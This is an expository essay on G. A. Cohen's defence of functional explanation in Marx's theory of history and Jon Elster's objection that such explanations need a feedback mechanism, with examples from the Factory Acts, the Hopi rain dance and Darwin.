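# Functional explanation in Marx's theory of history and the demand for a mechanism

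## The theory of productive forces and why it relies on functional explanation

Historical materialism is Karl Marx's theory of why one form of society gives way to another. Roughly, people's capacity to produce what they need grows over the centuries, and the way a society organises ownership and work changes to suit that capacity. Serfdom or wage labour lasts while it helps production grow and breaks down once it holds production back. The philosopher G. A. Cohen restated the theory as a set of exact claims in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He also argued that it depends on an unusual kind of explanation, in which an economic arrangement exists because of what it does for production. Critics, most prominently the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, replied that an arrangement's benefits cannot explain why it exists unless some process connects the two.

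Marx's main statement of the theory takes up a few paragraphs of his 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. He writes that people enter into relations of production "appropriate to a given stage" in the growth of their productive forces. Together these relations form the economic structure of society, on which law and politics rest. For a time the relations help the forces grow, but later they turn into "fetters". An era of social revolution then begins, and the rest of the social order sooner or later follows the change in its economic foundation. Marx adds that no social order perishes until it has developed all the productive forces it has room for.

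Marx had put the point more bluntly twelve years earlier, in a polemic against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. The hand-mill, he wrote, "gives you society with the feudal lord", and the steam-mill brings the industrial capitalist. He was deliberately explaining the social order by technique, though the claim is poor history if taken literally, since people ground grain by hand long before there were feudal lords. William Shaw's *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord* (1979) collects similar passages from across Marx's writings, against commentators who treat the preface as an anomaly.

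However, as Derek Sayer notes in *The Violence of Abstraction* (1987), the preface either leaves its key concepts undefined or defines them circularly. By the 1970s most Marxist theorists in the West had given up on the preface's theory, partly for political reasons that Andrew Levine and Erik Olin Wright explain in *Rationality and Class Struggle* (1980). If new relations of production cannot arise until the productive forces have developed enough, socialism depends less on transforming ownership directly than on economic growth, and the Soviet leadership had committed many brutalities in the name of growth. Cohen went back to the preface and defended it more or less as it stood. Levine and Wright thought he had shown it to be a serious position and very likely Marx's own, but they still judged the consensus against it basically sound.

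Cohen's book became the founding work of analytical Marxism, a school that took up Marx's questions with the ordinary tools of analytic philosophy, economics and political science, and denied that Marxism had a special method. Its other founders were Elster and the economist John Roemer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022), they met in an annual workshop, the September Group, whose members at first also called it the Non-Bullshit Marxism Group. Cohen and Elster had independently concluded that Marx's theory of history was committed to functional explanation. Cohen thought the commitment sound, but Elster deplored it and wanted to use game theory instead. They agreed about what a good argument looks like, which is one reason their dispute became so precise. Elster left the group in 1993 and later described non-bullshit Marxism as largely "an empty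 set". The remaining members shifted their attention towards distributive justice, as Chris Bertram observes in *On Joseph Heath's account of the trajectory of analytical Marxism* (2024).

### Forces, relations and superstructure

Productive forces are the tools, raw materials and premises people use to produce, together with their labour power, which includes strength, skill and technical knowledge. On a feudal estate they include the ploughs, oxen, fields and mill, and the peasants' knowledge of when to sow. In a cotton factory they include the engine, spinning machines and raw cotton, and the skills of the workers and engineers. "Technology" is therefore too narrow a word for them. Shaw suggests that skill and knowledge may be the most important productive forces.

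Relations of production are relations of effective control over the productive forces. A feudal lord controls much of the land and can make the serfs work it for him on certain days, while the serfs control their own tools and the rest of their working time. A factory owner controls the building and the machines, and the workers control only their own labour power, which they sell by the day or week. Marx makes the same distinction between forces and relations in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), where he writes that machinery "is merely a productive force", whereas the modern workshop that uses it is a social relation of production.

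The superstructure consists of the legal, political and other non-economic institutions that the economic structure is supposed to explain. For the estate, these include the manorial court and the law that ties serfs to the land. For the factory, they include contract law, the commercial courts, and a state that will send constables to protect the machines.

Cohen defines the relations of production by power rather than legal right. This matters because if ownership is a legal fact, the economic structure already contains law and can hardly explain it. Marx himself invites this problem by saying that "property relations" is just the legal name for relations of production. A person can keep a legal right after losing the power that usually goes with it. For example, a mill-owner whose workers have permanently locked him out keeps his title deeds but has lost his place in the relations of production.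 Some critics doubt that anyone can fully separate power from right, because in a settled society people mostly get their powers from their rights.

### The two theses

According to the development thesis, the productive forces tend to grow throughout history. Because this is only a tendency, a century of decline would not refute it. The forces have grown when producers need less labour to meet their own basic physical needs. If a village once needed ten hours of work a day to subsist and now needs six, its productive power has risen, however it uses the other four hours.

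Cohen's argument for the thesis rests on three premises about people and their situation. People live in scarcity, so they cannot satisfy their wants without labour they would rather avoid. They are intelligent enough to find better ways of producing. And they are at least somewhat rational, enough to adopt these improvements when they find them and to keep them. Marx wrote much the same in an 1846 letter that Shaw quotes: "Men never relinquish what they have won."

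Cohen deliberately leaves feudalism, capitalism and every other economic structure out of these premises, because he needs a source of growth that lies outside any particular set of relations. If the drive to improve production came only from, say, competition among capitalists, then the relations would explain the growth of the forces, which is the reverse of Cohen's theory. The socialist publication Left Voice calls the result fatalism and groups Cohen with Karl Kautsky and Georgii Plekhanov, who held similar views in the socialist movement before the First World War. The label fits badly, since the argument depends on what people want and choose. Its weak point is the step from what a sensible person would choose to what a whole society, with its rulers and its problems of coordination, actually does.

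According to the primacy thesis, the level of the productive forces explains the relations of production, and not the reverse. (Cohen's theory also includes a second primacy claim, that the economic structure explains the superstructure.) The primacy thesis rests partly on the claim that a given level of the forces is compatible with only a few types of economic structure. Where producers can barely feed themselves, there is no surplus for a ruling class to live on, and society is classless. A modest surplus can support lords or slave-owners but not sustained capitalist investment. A larger surplus makes capitalism possible, and on Cohen's reading, Marx expected a massive surplus to make a modern classless society possible.

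Compatibility alone does not establish the primacy of the productive forces, because if advanced machinery rules out slavery, slavery also rules out advanced machinery. The development thesis settles which of the two changes. The forces tend to grow and people do not willingly give up the gains, so the relations change when they no longer fit the forces. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) mentions that Cohen himself took the collapse of the Soviet Union as confirmation of the theory, on the ground that the level of the productive forces limits which forms of society are possible at any time. This is a fair inference from the theory, but a single failed state is weak evidence for it, given how many other things were wrong with the Soviet economy.

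### The puzzle

The obvious difficulty for the primacy thesis is that relations of production also affect the productive forces. In the preface, the relations are first "forms of development" of the forces and then fetters on them, and in both roles they affect how fast productive power grows. Marx and Engels go further in the *Communist Manifesto*, writing that the bourgeoisie "cannot exist without constantly revolutionising the instruments of production". An owner who ignores a cheaper method loses his trade to one who adopts it, so the economic structure seems to drive the technology.

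*The Poverty of Philosophy* contains an even more awkward case, because in Marx's own account something very like the capitalist employer existed before the steam-mill. Marx dates machinery proper from the end of the eighteenth century, but he places the workshop under a single employer well before that. He traces the workshop to the capital that accumulated after the discovery of America, to colonial trade, and to peasants who lost their living when landowners turned fields into pasture. Around 1600, he says, Dutch manufacture had hardly any division of labour. Merchants first brought workers and tools together in one place, then the work became more divided, and that division prompted new inventions.

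If "explains" simply means "brings about", then the forces bring about the relations, and the relations bring about growth in the forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Marx reports that Cohen accepted this as a contradiction, at least on the surface. It need not strictly be one, since wages can push up prices while prices push up wages. But in such a circle each side influences the other and neither is more basic, so the forces lose their primacy. Marxists had responded to the problem with phrases such as "determination in the last instance", or with talk of a dialectical connection, but Cohen found these too vague to help.

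His own solution is to concede the influence of the relations entirely and then build the explanation out of it. Capitalism does develop the productive forces, and that is why there is capitalism, when there is. The level of the forces comes in because it settles which relations would have this effect. Serfdom may suit a country of ox-ploughs and would choke a cotton mill. The explanation runs in this order:

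1. The productive forces of a society stand at a certain level.
2. At that level, relations of a certain type would promote further growth.
3. Because they would, relations of that type come into being, or persist.

The effect of the relations on the forces no longer conflicts with the primacy thesis, because that effect is the second step of the explanation. Fettering is the same explanation applied to the decline of relations. When the forces have grown so far that the old relations no longer promote their growth, the reason for those relations is gone, and they disappear.

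The workshop that came before the machines now fits the theory too. On this reading, it took hold because it would raise output at the level of skill and surplus Europe had reached by then. This makes the theory more consistent, but it also means that the order of events no longer counts against it. A critic has to find other evidence against the theory, such as an economic structure that blocked growth for centuries without being replaced.

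Cohen argues by elimination that Marx's theory relies on functional explanation. He doesn't maintain that Marx explicitly set out functional explanations. He claims only that Marx's statements tightly constrain what "explains" could mean, and that functional explanation is the most plausible candidate to satisfy those constraints. The strength of this argument depends on how complete its list of alternatives is. Shaw, writing at almost the same time, defended the primacy of the forces more simply. He argued that people reorganise production to avoid losing their productive gains, and that in the long run the relations follow the forces. But this seems to be a functional explanation with a suggested mechanism rather than an alternative, since the new relations still exist because of what they do for production.

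Cohen used an analogy to show that one thing can depend on another and still affect it. Four struts driven into the ground will sway in a light wind, but with a roof fixed on top they stand firm in a much stronger one. The struts hold up the roof, and the roof steadies the struts. Cohen meant the analogy primarily for the superstructure. On his view, property law owes its character to the economic structure and also keeps that structure in place, since a mill-owner without courts or constables would need a private army. The relations of production likewise affect the productive forces that explain them, since A can functionally explain B only if B has an effect on A.

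### Function, explanation and intention

The picture leaves out how the roof gets onto its struts. A builder who knows what roofs do puts it there, but Marx's history has no equivalent of a builder. Distinguishing three easily confused statements helps show what is missing as a result.

A functional description reports a useful effect of something without explaining why that thing exists or occurs. "Rain helps flowers to grow" is a functional description. It doesn't explain why it rains, and rain also falls on bare rock. A functional explanation claims that the useful effect accounts for the thing that produces it. Cohen's usual example is that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones facilitate flight. Writers on society often slide from description to explanation. For example, serfdom may have secured a labour force where land was plentiful and workers were few, but evidence of this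 effect does not establish the much larger claim that serfdom existed because of it.

An intentional explanation appeals to effects that somebody anticipates. If a landowner drains a marsh because he expects a bigger harvest, his expectation explains why he drains it, even if the field floods and the harvest never comes. A functional explanation doesn't require anyone to anticipate the benefit, but the thing being explained must really tend to produce it. If everyone believed an economic structure was productive when it in fact stifled production, their belief might explain the structure, but Cohen's theory could not.

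In his essay "Forces and Relations of Production", Cohen accepts that an event cannot be explained by its effects. He takes a functional explanation to say that an event occurred because the situation was such that an event of that type would have a certain effect. The situation precedes the event, so the explanation doesn't make a later event cause an earlier one. For example, before the ancestors of birds had hollow bones, it was already true that lighter bones would help them to fly. Cohen calls a general law of this form a consequence law, and he holds that good evidence for such a law can justify a functional explanation before anyone knows the mechanism behind it.

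The cause then comes before its effect, but we still need to know how a benefit can produce the thing that provides it. Most things that would be useful never come to exist. More rain would help flowers in a desert, but that does not make it rain. In the case of birds, natural selection connects the benefit to the trait, because those with lighter skeletons flew better and left more offspring. In the case of the marsh, the landowner's foresight makes the connection. Marx did not believe in a mind that guides history, yet the French philosopher Simone Weil complained that he had credited matter with "an unceasing aspiration towards the best", which only minds have. If a new economic structure would raise a society's productive power, but nobody sets it up for that purpose, how could that benefit bring the structure about?

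## Cohen's case that a functional explanation can stand without a known mechanism

Cohen thought that people can have good reason to believe that a benefit brings an arrangement about before they can say how. Someone who has never heard of oxygen can still be sure that a match lit because somebody struck it. He makes the same case for functional explanations in the ninth and tenth chapters of his book, published in Spanish as *La teoría de la historia de Karl Marx* (1986). He writes that whenever a functional explanation is true, we know from experience that some fuller account of how it works is also true. In his introduction to *Analytical Marxism* (1986), John Roemer describes Cohen's dispute with Elster as narrow. Cohen and Elster both wanted to trace historical change to the rational behaviour of individuals, but they disagreed about whether one has to understand the small-scale mechanisms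 before one has explained an event.

### Hempel's doubt

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel held that an explanation is an argument. Its premises include at least one law and some particular facts, and its conclusion is what we want to explain. For example, all copper conducts electricity and this wire is copper, so this wire conducts electricity. Hempel and Oppenheim set out this model in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* in 1948, and in 1959 Hempel asked whether functional explanations could meet its standard.

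One of his examples was the heartbeat in vertebrates. As Cummins, in *Functional analysis*, presents it, Hempel took the statement of the heartbeat's function to mean that it circulates the blood, and that this secures conditions the organism needs in order to work properly, such as a supply of nutriment and the removal of waste. To explain why vertebrates have a heartbeat, the argument would have to run like this:

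1. This animal is working properly.
2. It works properly only if something supplies nutriment and removes waste.
3. A heartbeat would do that.
4. Therefore the animal has a heartbeat.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a mechanical pump would do the job too. The premises establish only that the animal has something that meets the need. Hempel raised the same objection to functional explanations of the rain dances of the Hopi, a Native American people of Arizona. Sociologists often say that these dances hold the group together, whether or not rain comes. But another ceremony might do that just as well, so the dance's function does not explain why the Hopi perform this dance in particular.

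Cohen's more basic objection to arguments of this form was that they would not explain anything even if they were valid. A need can be good evidence that something meets it without being the reason that thing exists. For example, mammals can exist only if there is oxygen in the atmosphere, so their existence shows that there is oxygen, but it is not why the oxygen is there. Similarly, one can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but the calculation does not explain why the pole is that high.

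### Consequence laws

Cohen therefore puts a different law into the premises. Hempel's candidate was a law about what a system needs in order to work, whereas Cohen's consequence law is about what happens when an event would have a certain effect. With the times marked, it has this form:

*If an event of type E at time t₁ would bring about an event of type F at time t₂, then an event of type E occurs at time t₃.*

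An effect never comes before its cause, so t₂ is never earlier than t₁. The time t₃ is never earlier than t₁ either. To turn the law into an explanation, one adds a second premise, that E would bring about F in the situation at hand. It then follows that E occurs.

Rendueles (2006), in *Explicación funcional y sociología popular*, abbreviates the law as (E → F) → E. In elementary logic, "E → F" is true whenever E is false, which makes the whole formula equivalent to E, so the law would only assert that E happens. The inner arrow has to mean "would bring about", which can be true or false of a society in which E has not yet happened. Cohen admitted in a footnote that some of his more logically minded colleagues disputed his formal version, and that they were still arguing as the book went to press.

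In the Hopi case, E is a rain dance and F is a rise in social cohesion. Suppose a quarrel on Monday leaves a village in a state where a dance on Tuesday would reconcile people by Wednesday, and the village does dance on Tuesday. Cohen explains the dance by the village's state on Monday, not by the reconciliation on Wednesday. In a passage quoted in Erik Olin Wright's lecture notes, *Classical Historical Materialism* (2008), Cohen attributes the performance to "this dispositional fact about the society", namely that a rain dance would make it more cohesive.

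A dispositional fact is a fact about what something would do in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile even while it stands untouched on a shelf. Similarly, Wright points out that even when nobody is dancing, Hopi society must be one that rain dances would strengthen.

People who give functional explanations usually mention the later effect, and Cohen explains why with an analogy. Suppose someone asks why a man looked so ill yesterday and is told that he died of cancer today. Today's death did not make him look ill yesterday, but it lets the listener infer that he already had cancer, which explains his appearance. Similarly, when an anthropologist mentions the cohesion that followed a dance, the listener can infer what condition the society was in beforehand.

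Most truths about what an event would cause do not support a consequence law. It is true nearly all the time that lightning would cause thunder if it struck now, yet lightning is rare, so the disposition to produce thunder does not explain lightning. Cohen also notes that the form of the law does not require the effect to be beneficial. If fragile glasses were more likely to be knocked over because they were fragile, their fragility would explain the knocks. In the 1978 book, a functional explanation is a consequence explanation in which the effect benefits something.

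Rendueles argues that talk of dispositions is credible when we believe in some hidden mechanism. We are confident that a dry lump of sugar would dissolve in water because we assume it has the same inner structure as lumps that have already dissolved. It is much less clear what we are assuming about a society, and Rendueles adds that we may have only a vague idea of what social cohesion is. According to him, the anthropologist Mary Douglas complained that writers keep returning to the Hopi dance and sometimes get the anthropology badly wrong. Rendueles's worry is fair when applied to the inner part of the law, the claim that a dance would increase cohesion. However, we could know exactly how dancing reconciles people and still not know why a society that would benefit from a dance goes on to hold one, which is the gap that matters for Marx.

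Adding a consequence law to the premises makes it possible to deduce that the Hopi perform the rain dance. Hempel's point about substitutes then becomes a reason to doubt the law. If other ceremonies would also strengthen cohesion, and the Hopi don't perform them, it is unclear why usefulness should be enough in the case of the rain dance. Cohen replies that substitutes may be rarer than they seem. A feast that unites another people might not unite the Hopi, if only ceremonies from their own tradition can do so.

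If this is wrong, Cohen adds tradition to the law, so that people perform a ceremony when it would strengthen cohesion and is already in their repertoire. The explanation is then only partly functional, but the same is true in biology, where genetic variation has to produce a useful trait before it can spread. If that fails as well, he settles for explaining why the Hopi perform some unifying ceremony or other. We are often content with an explanation this general. When a glass breaks, we want to know why it broke, and few of us ask why the pieces have the shapes they do.

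It matters little if the explanation in the Hopi case accounts only for "some ceremony or other", but the same limitation would be more serious for Marx. If serfdom and slavery would have served production equally well at some level of the productive forces, then the forces explain only why one or the other existed, and something else has to explain which. Cohen accepts much of this. Wright reports that Cohen divides history into four stages: society before classes, class society before capitalism, capitalism, and a future society without classes. Cohen thinks the theory contains no general claim about the order of slavery, feudalism and other precapitalist forms.

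### Evidence before a mechanism

Suppose that shoe factories have grown larger, and somebody proposes that they grew because large factories make shoes more cheaply. This proposal relies on the consequence law that scale increases whenever an increase would cut costs. An investigator can test the law on another industry. If larger workshops would also cut costs in clothing, the law predicts that clothing workshops will grow. Finding that they grow would support the law, and finding that they stay small would be a counterexample.

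Cohen allows the investigator to respond to a counterexample by adding a condition, for instance that owners can raise the money to expand. This is normal practice in science, but each new condition needs its own test, otherwise no failure will count against the law. The investigator does not have to know whether the owners planned the growth or whether competition drove out the small producers. If scale rises when, and only when, a rise would cut costs, that is already a reason to think something favours large scale because it is cheaper.

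However, a correlation of this kind can be perfect and still explain nothing, as Cohen's own example shows. Certain flowers close their petals at nightfall, which saves their scent for the hours when insects are about. The petals close just when closing is useful, but they are responding to the fading light, not to the insects. The fading light also sends the insects away, which makes closing useful. The usefulness of closing on a given night is therefore a side effect of the fading light and doesn't cause the petals to close, much as a barometer reading goes along with the weather without producing it. A sceptic could say that every supposed functional explanation is like this. Elster's own counterexamples to consequence laws would rely on the same weakness.

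Cohen answers by asking instead why this plant species became sensitive to light in the first place. Part of the answer is that plants with this sensitivity did better than plants without it. The trait is still useful, but its past usefulness is what explains it. Cohen also considers a population of giraffes with necks a little under two metres long, living among acacias so tall that longer necks would improve their chances of survival. Many generations later, their necks are longer. The sceptic may say that the trees caused this, with some help from random variation. Cohen agrees, but asks why the trees had this effect. The only good answer is that giraffes with longer necks do better among trees of that height, which is the dispositional fact the sceptic wanted to leave out.

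This reply refutes the claim that dispositions never explain anything. But Cohen can tell the giraffe case from the petal case only because he knows how evolution works and what makes petals close. Someone who had just the two correlations could not tell which was explanatory. Experiments and a wide range of cases can also rule out a hidden common cause when the mechanism is unknown, and doctors have often known that a drug works long before they knew how.

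However, historians can run few experiments, and Wright counts only two transitions in Cohen's four-stage scheme that have happened. Many societies went through each of them, but often because a neighbour conquered them or capitalism spread from elsewhere, so these cases are hardly independent trials. Cohen's argument shows that evidence could support a consequence law about economic structures without a mechanism, but it is very doubtful that the historical record contains enough of that evidence.

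### Naturalists before Darwin

Cohen's favourite precedent was biology before Charles Darwin. Naturalists could see that animals and plants are well equipped for the lives they lead, and could reasonably infer that organisms have this equipment because it is useful. Darwin later discovered how the usefulness of a trait leads organisms to have it. In Cohen's view, this discovery vindicated the earlier explanations instead of replacing them.

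Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms change through the use of their organs and pass on the changes, gave a different account of the same fact. A follower of Lamarck and a follower of Darwin could agree that giraffes have long necks because long necks are useful, and disagree only about the mechanism. The explanation they share must then have some content that is independent of either theory.

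The philosopher Peter Singer, reviewing the book in December 1979, was not persuaded and accused Cohen of sharing a popular misconception about Darwin. Cohen replied in The New York Review of Books in February 1980 that he knew Darwin was not the first to notice that long necks help giraffes survive. He agreed that Darwin's distinctive insight was into the mechanism, but held that this insight helps explain the fact that species have valuable features because they are valuable, and does not overturn it.

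Singer reread the pages and withdrew the charge about a popular misconception, but maintained that Cohen had made a "more sophisticated" error. A Darwinian, he argued, need only say how differences in neck length affected the ability of earlier giraffes to survive and reproduce, and doesn't have to mention the function of long necks or their value to the species.

Singer seems to be right about the value to the species. A trait spreads when the animals that have it leave more offspring than the others, even if the species as a whole gains nothing. Cohen could restate his dispositional fact in terms of individual giraffes and keep most of his argument. But the correction matters for the analogy with history, because an economic structure might raise the output of a whole society without benefiting anyone in a position to introduce it.

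Singer had also suggested that Marx's theory was teleological in an unscientific way, meaning that it credited history with a purpose. Cohen answered that failing to specify a mechanism does not commit anyone to believing in a hidden purpose. He said that Darwin, before he worked out natural selection, believed that organisms have useful features because those features are useful, and that this did not make him a believer in design. Singer then explained that he had offered the suggestion only as a possible reason why Cohen's attempt to make the theory scientific was not entirely convincing.

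Many naturalists before Darwin fit Cohen's analogy less well than Darwin does, because they believed in a designer. That belief gave them a mechanism, though the wrong one, and their confidence in functional explanations partly depended on it.

Cohen later withdrew part of the position he had defended against Singer. The book treated functional explanation as one kind of consequence explanation, so any support biology gave to functional explanations also counted as support for consequence explanations. In a 1982 article in *Inquiry*, he contrasted the two, which he presented as a revision of the book. He now questioned whether evolutionary biology supports functional explanations at all.

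Cohen still held that Marx's theory explains things by their propensity to have certain effects. He went on to defend consequence explanation in its own right, against doubts about whether such explanations are possible and how anyone could know them to be true. His central position no longer depended on what biologists mean by a function. But the comparison with Darwin had been the book's main support for the claim that some functional explanations are true, and after 1982 he could not rely on it in the same way.

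### Four elaborations

Cohen uses the term "elaboration" for an account of how a functional explanation works. He describes four kinds, and his main illustration is again an industry whose firms have grown because larger scale cuts costs.

In a purposive elaboration, managers know that larger plants would lower the cost of each unit, and they expand to get the savings. The industry need not be competitive, since Soviet planners could make the same decision for the whole industry. The fact that scale would cut costs still helps explain the expansion, because it is why the managers' belief is sound.

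Cohen thought Marxists underused this kind of account because they feared sounding like conspiracy theorists. He cites the historian Christopher Hill on the English nobles and gentry who defended the bishops in 1641. They doubted they could still control the state without the church's help, and some of them said so.

A Darwinian elaboration works even if the managers don't know that size saves money. Some firms grow for other reasons, perhaps because their owners enjoy the prestige of a big company or want to reduce friction among the directors. These firms can sell more cheaply, and the others fail. The growth is random only in that its causes have nothing to do with costs. Cohen points out that in this case the savings explain why the industry comes to consist of large firms, but not why any individual firm grew.

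The same distinction applies to a story Cohen tells earlier in the chapter. Ten communities are close to falling apart because they have no religion. A prophet visits all of them, but only one accepts his teaching, and its members do so because they like the look of him. The other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion, but that isn't why it adopted one. Cohen tells the story as a warning that a need doesn't explain what meets it. Yet the story is also very close to a Darwinian elaboration, since the need for religion does explain why the only surviving community is religious.

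Cohen's example of the Lamarckian kind is an animal whose teeth grow sharper because it keeps chewing food that sharp teeth chew best. The animal does not intend the change, and no rival has to die for it to happen. Cohen applies the idea to doctrines, which people can adapt to new purposes by a small change of emphasis, as they have done many times with Christianity. He doesn't apply it to firms, but a workshop that keeps accepting larger orders might gradually acquire the storerooms, foremen and routines of a factory in the same way, although nobody planned to build one.

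Cohen treats the last kind, which involves self-deception, as a special case of the purposive kind. The benefit influences people's thinking without their fully recognising it. He calls this fanciful for firms, presumably because managers have no reason to deceive themselves about wanting to cut costs. It is much more plausible for political and religious beliefs. A landowner may sincerely believe that God ordained the social order, and might find that belief harder to keep if he noticed how well it served his interests.

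Cohen does not think the list is complete, and he expects the kinds to mix. Competition might gradually shift an industry towards larger firms until managers notice why those firms are doing well and start to expand on purpose. The kinds should also leave different traces. If managers expanded to save money, there should be evidence of that aim in their letters and accounts, whereas a Darwinian process should show up as a run of failures among small firms. So researchers can at least use an explanation that lacks a mechanism to work out where to look for one.

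### How the forces would select the relations

Historical materialism most needs an elaboration of the primacy thesis. Cohen conceded in his letter to the *Review* that Marx, unlike Darwin, had not described the mechanisms his explanations involve, and he called his own tenth chapter "an attempt to fill this gap".

Earlier in the book, Cohen had named class struggle as one of the main means by which the productive forces prevail over the relations of production. He now describes those remarks as preliminary and extends them by a few pages. To explain why the class that would manage production best should come to power, he argues that people in general have an interest in stable and thriving production, so the class best able to provide it finds allies in other classes. He says this is part of the answer.

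His most concrete example combines purpose with competition. Landowners in a commercialising economy borrow from a rising bourgeoisie. Some can't repay and lose their land, and others reorganise their estates along capitalist lines because they are afraid of losing theirs too. The example shows who changes the relations of production and why. But it depends on already well-developed markets and credit, so it does little to explain how any earlier form of society arose.

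Cohen also allows that historians may never find adaptations as unmistakable as those in biology. For the firms, he could point to managers who choose a larger scale or to a market that removes the firms that stay small. For economic structures in general, he can point mainly to the interest most people share in better production. To act on that interest, they would have to recognise which class could satisfy it and then cooperate against the people who hold power, often at great risk to themselves. Cohen gives some reasons why this could happen, but he does not show that it usually would.

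## Elster's case that a functional explanation needs a feedback loop

Cohen was willing to accept a functional explanation before looking for its mechanism. Jon Elster thought the mechanism had to come first. In his *Reply to comments* (1983), Elster ranks his commentators by how far he disagrees with them. He places the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs close to himself, since they differ only about which unintended processes can support a functional explanation and how much these processes matter. With Cohen "the disagreement goes deeper", because Cohen thinks a functional explanation doesn't require any knowledge of the mechanism.

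### Five conditions

Elster set out his requirements in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983). Suppose that a practice or institution X has an effect Y on a group Z. Then Y functionally explains X if and only if all of these hold:

1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend Y.
4. The members of Z do not recognise Y, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
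5. Y keeps X going through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

Much of this comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. In 1949 he distinguished the "manifest" functions of a practice, which participants intend and recognise, from its "latent" functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. The Hopi rain dance came into this debate as one of his examples. Elster thought that Merton and his followers often described a latent function and treated it as an explanation without supplying the feedback loop.

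The idea of the loop owes most to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who drew functional explanations as causal diagrams in *Constructing Social Theories* (1968). He borrowed an example from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who reported that Trobriand islanders performed magic before fishing on the open sea but not before fishing in the safe lagoon. Danger makes the fishermen anxious, and the ritual, which they think protects the canoe, calms them. If the relief also makes them more likely to repeat the ritual before the next dangerous trip, then this calming effect helps to keep the ritual going.

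The conditions about intention and recognition separate functional explanations from intentional ones, but they don't make an explanation stronger. If the fishermen performed the ritual to calm down, their aim would explain it without a feedback loop.

Elster's kind of functional explanation also covers less than Cohen's. Elster requires that the thing explained be a recurring pattern, so that its earlier effects can help cause its later occurrences. This can explain why a ritual or a law persists, but not how it began. Cohen's consequence laws concern what an event would bring about, so in principle they could also explain its first occurrence. The difference matters for Marx, who wanted to explain the rise of capitalism as well as its survival.

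### What the state does for capital

Marxists have often held that the capitalist state acts as it does because doing so serves capital. The English Factory Acts are a good test of this claim. Parliament limited children's working hours in 1833, and in 1847 it limited women and young people to ten hours a day. Marx thought that unlimited hours were wearing out the workforce, much as greedy farming wears out the soil, and that capital itself therefore needed a limit.

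The claim meets Elster's conditions fairly well, except for the feedback loop. Shorter hours plausibly gave employers healthier workers. This benefited the mill-owners as a class, but none could easily have secured it alone, because a mill that cut its hours would have borne the cost while its rivals could later hire the same workers. Supporters of the Acts mostly had other aims. Some wanted to protect children, and some landowners wanted revenge on the manufacturers who had campaigned for cheap imported corn. Many mill-owners seem not to have recognised the benefit, since they predicted that the Acts would ruin them.

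Kai Nielsen, in *What is Alive and What is Dead in Marx and Marxism* (1993), reports Elster's complaint that in *Capital* the factory laws appear as if by magic to meet capital's needs. Elster took this for a remnant of the belief that history has a goal. Nielsen thinks that Marx inherited only the vocabulary of that belief from Hegel, and that a careful reconstruction of functional explanation survives Elster's criticism. Such a reconstruction would still have to explain how the benefit to the mill-owners got the factory laws passed or kept them in force.

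If the mill-owners stopped asking for repeal because they saw that they were doing well under the Acts, then they recognised the benefit, and their own wishes explain why the Acts survived. Governments may instead have protected the workforce because they depended on taxing what it produced. Elster agrees that a state needs a prosperous capitalist class to tax, but this is also a reason that ministers can see and act on. The need for revenue also explains much less than the original claim, since it still leaves a government many policies to choose from.

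Elster thinks that Marx's journalism on English politics supports the same conclusion. On his reading in *Further thoughts on Marxism, functionalism and game theory* (1986), aristocratic landowners ran the government and the capitalists were content to let them. Had the capitalists taken over, the workers would have faced one enemy instead of two, and the conflict would have become more intense. The government knew this, and could pursue its own aims as long as it neither ruined industry nor provoked the capitalists into seizing power. Marx nevertheless treated this freedom as something the capitalists had granted for their own benefit. Elster compares the government to a farmer and the capitalists to a goose that lays golden eggs. The farmer has every reason to keep the goose alive, but that does not make the goose his master.

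The claim about the state also risks being impossible to refute, a problem Elster raised in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), which Erik Olin Wright discussed with his students in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004). A law may serve an individual capitalist who wants profit now. If it hurts him, it may still serve the capitalist class, which sometimes has to restrain its greedier members. If it hurts the class too, it may serve "Capital", which needs to look legitimate. A theorist who can switch between these will find that every law serves capital somehow. He can also choose how far ahead to look. A tax that costs employers money this year may bring social peace in ten years.

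Cohen was just as impatient with this sort of theorising. He wrote that welfare benefits and legal protection for trade unions might serve capitalism indirectly, but that this has to be argued carefully. He also complained that such theorists go from saying that a policy is useful to saying that its usefulness explains it, often without noticing. Both he and Elster rejected careless functional explanations, but they disagreed about whether a well-tested consequence law could substitute for the missing feedback loop.

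### How a true law can mislead

Elster has two arguments that a consequence law could hold without exception and still not give the explanation.

His first example comes from the historian Paul Veyne. Poor people in Greek and Roman antiquity largely accepted their position, which was convenient for their rulers. According to Veyne, the rulers did not cause this acceptance. People in a hopeless position tend to talk themselves out of wanting what they can't have, because it is painful to go on wanting it. Elster adds that this happens only where inequality is severe. Under moderate inequality, people would not resign themselves, but they would not revolt either, so the rulers would have no use for their resignation.

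Severe inequality therefore makes people resigned and also makes their resignation useful to their rulers. People would resign themselves whenever this would be useful to their rulers, but the usefulness would not cause the resignation, because inequality causes both. Cohen's example of flowers that close at nightfall has the same structure.

Elster's second argument is that a law can guarantee a result without explaining it in every case, because of pre-emption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same result. He changes the example and supposes, though he doesn't believe it, that the rulers could persuade their subjects to resign themselves to their position and did so whenever the subjects thought otherwise. The usefulness of resignation would then guarantee that it occurs. But in a city whose inhabitants had already resigned themselves, the rulers would have nothing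 left to do, and the benefit to them would not explain what the inhabitants believed.

Cohen replied that common causes and pre-emption create difficulties for every explanation that relies on laws. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but low air pressure causes both. A man who swallows a fatal dose of arsenic at breakfast will be dead by evening, but if a coach runs him over and kills him at noon, the arsenic is not the cause of his death. Nobody concludes from such cases that laws cannot support causal explanations. Investigators look for further cases in which one possible cause is present without the other, and Cohen recommended testing consequence laws the same way. For example, one could look for a severely unequal society in which a foreign garrison made revolt hopeless, so that the rulers had little to gain from a resigned population. If the poor resigned themselves there too, the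 benefit to rulers was probably not the reason for resignation elsewhere either.

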